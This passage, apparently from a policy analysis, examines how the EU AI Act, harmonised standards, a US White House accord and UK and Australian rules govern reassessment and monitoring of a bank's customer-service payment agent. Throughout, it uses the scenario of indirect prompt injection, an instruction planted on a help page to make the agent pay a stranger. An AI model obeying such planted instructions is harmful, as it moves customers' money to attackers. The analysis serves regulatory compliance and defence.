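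Indirect prompt injection is not on Article 15's list, but an instruction planted to make the agent pay a stranger is plainly an attempt to change its outputs. The article sets no failure rate, so "appropriate" is about as open to argument as "withstand" in ETSI's baseline. It is more definite about timing, because the requirement continues after release. If attackers found a technique in 2028 that worked on half of all attempts, the agent would probably no longer comply with Article 15, even though the bank had changed nothing.

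Under the July amendment, a high-risk system also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, and satisfies the conditions in that law. The recitals, which explain the law's aims, limit this to requirements that the manufacturer's declaration covers. The provision will mainly help companies that sell software or devices. The bank probably could not use it, because it runs its agent as a service for its own customers.

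### Would the September changes require a new assessment?

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment "in the event of a substantial modification", even if the same organisation keeps using the system. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For the bank, we assume that the high-risk rules had applied throughout 2026 and that the March assessment was its conformity assessment.

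Replacing the model would very probably count. The bank had not planned it in March, and a different model may be much easier to fool. The law is unclear on whether a change "affects" compliance if the agent still meets every requirement afterwards. The wording of a recital is broader: a change counts if it "may affect" compliance, and the examples include a new operating system or software architecture. A new model is at least as big a change. The bank could argue that its tests showed no loss of security, but it would first have to run and document those tests, which is much of the work of a new self-assessment.

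The tool for changing customers' contact details would probably count too, because it gives attackers a new target. It may also alter the intended purpose, depending on how the bank described that purpose in March. Changing a phone number falls outside "answering questions and making payments" but arguably within "customer service". A broad description would help the bank in September, but it would require the March assessment to cover far more of what the agent might do.

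Under Article 43 of the Act, a change to a system that continues to learn after release is not a substantial modification if the provider settled it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The bank's agent does not learn from its conversations, so this exception does not cover it. But the general definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes, which suggests that the bank could plan some changes to the agent in advance.

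It is unclear how detailed such a plan must be. If the bank had built the contact-details tool and tested it against attacks in March but switched it on in September, it would have a good case. A sentence saying that it "may update the model from time to time" would almost certainly be too vague. A harder case is a plan to adopt the vendor's next model only if the agent made no unauthorised payments in 4,000 new attacks. The bank would have fixed the test in advance, but nobody in March could have described the model. The Commission has to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and this is one of the most important points for it to clarify.

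| What happened | New assessment under Article 43? | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaced the model | Very probably | Whether a change "affects" compliance if the agent still passes |
| The bank connected a second tool | Probably | Whether the tool fits the purpose documented in March |
| The vendor made a small, unannounced update | Possibly | How small a change can be, and how the bank would find out |
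| The partner company edited a help page | Probably not | Whether retrieved documents are part of the system |
| Customers began uploading invoices | Probably not | Whether the documented purpose included this use |
| Attackers got better tools | No, because the system is the same | Whether the agent still meets Article 15 |

Contracts can partly address unannounced model updates. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The July amendment added fines for breaking this rule. The rule does not mention notice of model updates, but a bank can hardly decide whether it needs a new assessment without that notice, so its lawyers should ask for it explicitly in the contract.

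A company that buys a finished high-risk agent should be careful when it adds tools. If the bank had bought the whole agent and then substantially modified it, it would have become the provider, with all the provider's duties. Under the amended rules, the original provider would have to disclose known failures, give access for testing and hand over enough documentation to assess compliance.

### Monitoring after release

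The last three events in the table may never trigger a new assessment, so providers rely on monitoring to catch their effects. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, so they can judge whether it still meets the requirements. They must write a monitoring plan before release and keep it in the technical documentation.

If monitoring gives the bank reason to think that the agent no longer complies, the bank must immediately correct the fault, disable the agent or withdraw it. The Act legally requires an EU bank to review its logs, whereas EN 304 223 only recommends that organisations analyse theirs.

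But the Act does not set an interval or require the monitoring to be automatic. The bank could attack its agent every night, as in ETSI's method for continuous assessment, or it could try to defend a review of complaints and a test every quarter. The Commission was going to set a binding template for the monitoring plan, but in July the European Union replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers could adapt monitoring to their own organisation. This flexibility is sensible for companies as different as a hospital supplier and a bank, but it makes weak plans harder to challenge. The deadline also leaves only three months between the guidance and the first high-risk duties.

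Providers must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them. These include serious harm to people's health or property and breaches of fundamental rights. One stolen payment of 900 euros would probably not qualify, but thousands of such payments might. The Act narrows this duty for companies that already report incidents under equivalent EU rules, and the bank may be one of them.

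A national financial supervisor would normally enforce the Act against the bank. If the vendor had built the whole agent on its own model, the Commission's AI Office would supervise the vendor instead. The July amendment gives the AI Office power to inspect premises, demand access to a system and appoint independent auditors. It can also impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover for each day it refuses to comply. Officials use these powers when they suspect a problem or choose to check, and neither supervisor has to test the agent on a schedule.

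### Presumption of conformity

A company cannot tell from a word like "appropriate" whether it has done enough. Harmonised standards are supposed to solve this through the presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission, when a company follows a standard cited in the Official Journal, the burden of proof shifts to public authorities. A supervisor that doubted the bank's procedures would have to show what was wrong with them.

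The presumption covers only the legal requirements that an annex to the standard matches to particular clauses, and an authority can still disprove it. Codes of practice under the Act do not give this presumption.

By December 2026, CEN and CENELEC had adopted EN 18286, the standard for quality management. Digital Policy Alert gives the adoption date as 12 July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a set of requirements and guidance for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. The bank could use it to show that it has a proper procedure for deciding when a new model needs a new assessment, but not to show that the agent resists planted instructions.

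In its 2025 request for the standards, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. The July amendment refers to a presumption for both groups of articles, and the Commission has cited the standard, so companies can probably rely on it, although no court has settled this yet.

The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft, so following it does not yet give providers a presumption of conformity. The Commission cannot cite it until CEN and CENELEC have finished it and the Commission has reviewed it. EN 18286 took 94 days to get from adoption to citation. At the same speed, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the cybersecurity standard by 30 August 2027 for providers to have the presumption when the duties begin. The review could take longer, since the Commission has already rejected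 one version. If the standard is late, providers will still have to meet Article 15 and will have to prove compliance without it.

The bank's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity because the Commission has not cited that standard under the Act. The Act also has a different aim, which is to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank could follow a well-run process and decide that occasionally refusing credit wrongly would cost it little and was an acceptable risk. That might satisfy an ISO auditor, but a supervisor would ask what happened to the people refused. The bank can still use records from its ISO audit, such as those showing who approved each change, as evidence under the Act.

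### The White House Accord

In the United States, the largest developers have made voluntary promises instead. In September 2026, several of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. On 3 December, officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set some dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported the White House's account of what they agreed:

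- By 31 December 2026, the companies will form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". They will also announce a process for introducing internal controls, partly to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance with the Accord.

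The announcement did not specify how often the audits must happen, what standard the auditors should apply, how much access they will get, or whether anyone outside the companies will read their findings. "Monitor" suggests repeated work, but a company could use the word for one visit a year. An auditor who spent two weeks reading documents would meet the deadline just as well as a team that spent 11 weeks inside the company, as METR's researchers did at Anthropic.

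The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first the auditors may have no agreed requirements to check against. The auditors could use that month to criticise the draft standards, if the companies let them.

The Accord goes further than the AI Act in one respect by involving an outside auditor, which the Act would not require for the bank's agent. But the Accord's dates are promises, so a company that misses one breaks no law. The controls also mainly address what the companies' own models might do, so the bank could not learn from them whether an outsider could fool its agent. Federal rules are firmer for cloud companies that sell to US government agencies, because FedRAMP requires these companies to keep supplying evidence of their security.

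### Britain and Australia

Britain tends to favour baseline security requirements. The government's code of practice on AI security is voluntary, and it applies more pressure through procurement, by requiring Cyber Essentials certification for certain contracts. But the annual assessment covers only matters such as firewalls and software updates, so a vendor could replace its AI model the day after certification and the next assessment would not examine the change.

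Australia tends to favour continuing duties, at least in finance, where APRA can use its existing powers to press firms to monitor their AI systems. APRA could therefore question an Australian bank today about a model that nobody had reassessed, while the EU AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply to German banks until December 2027.

In the meantime, the German bank must still comply with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. The act has applied since January 2025 and requires most financial firms to test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. A bank would find it hard to leave a payment agent out of those tests, but the law does not specifically require the tester to plant an instruction on a help page.
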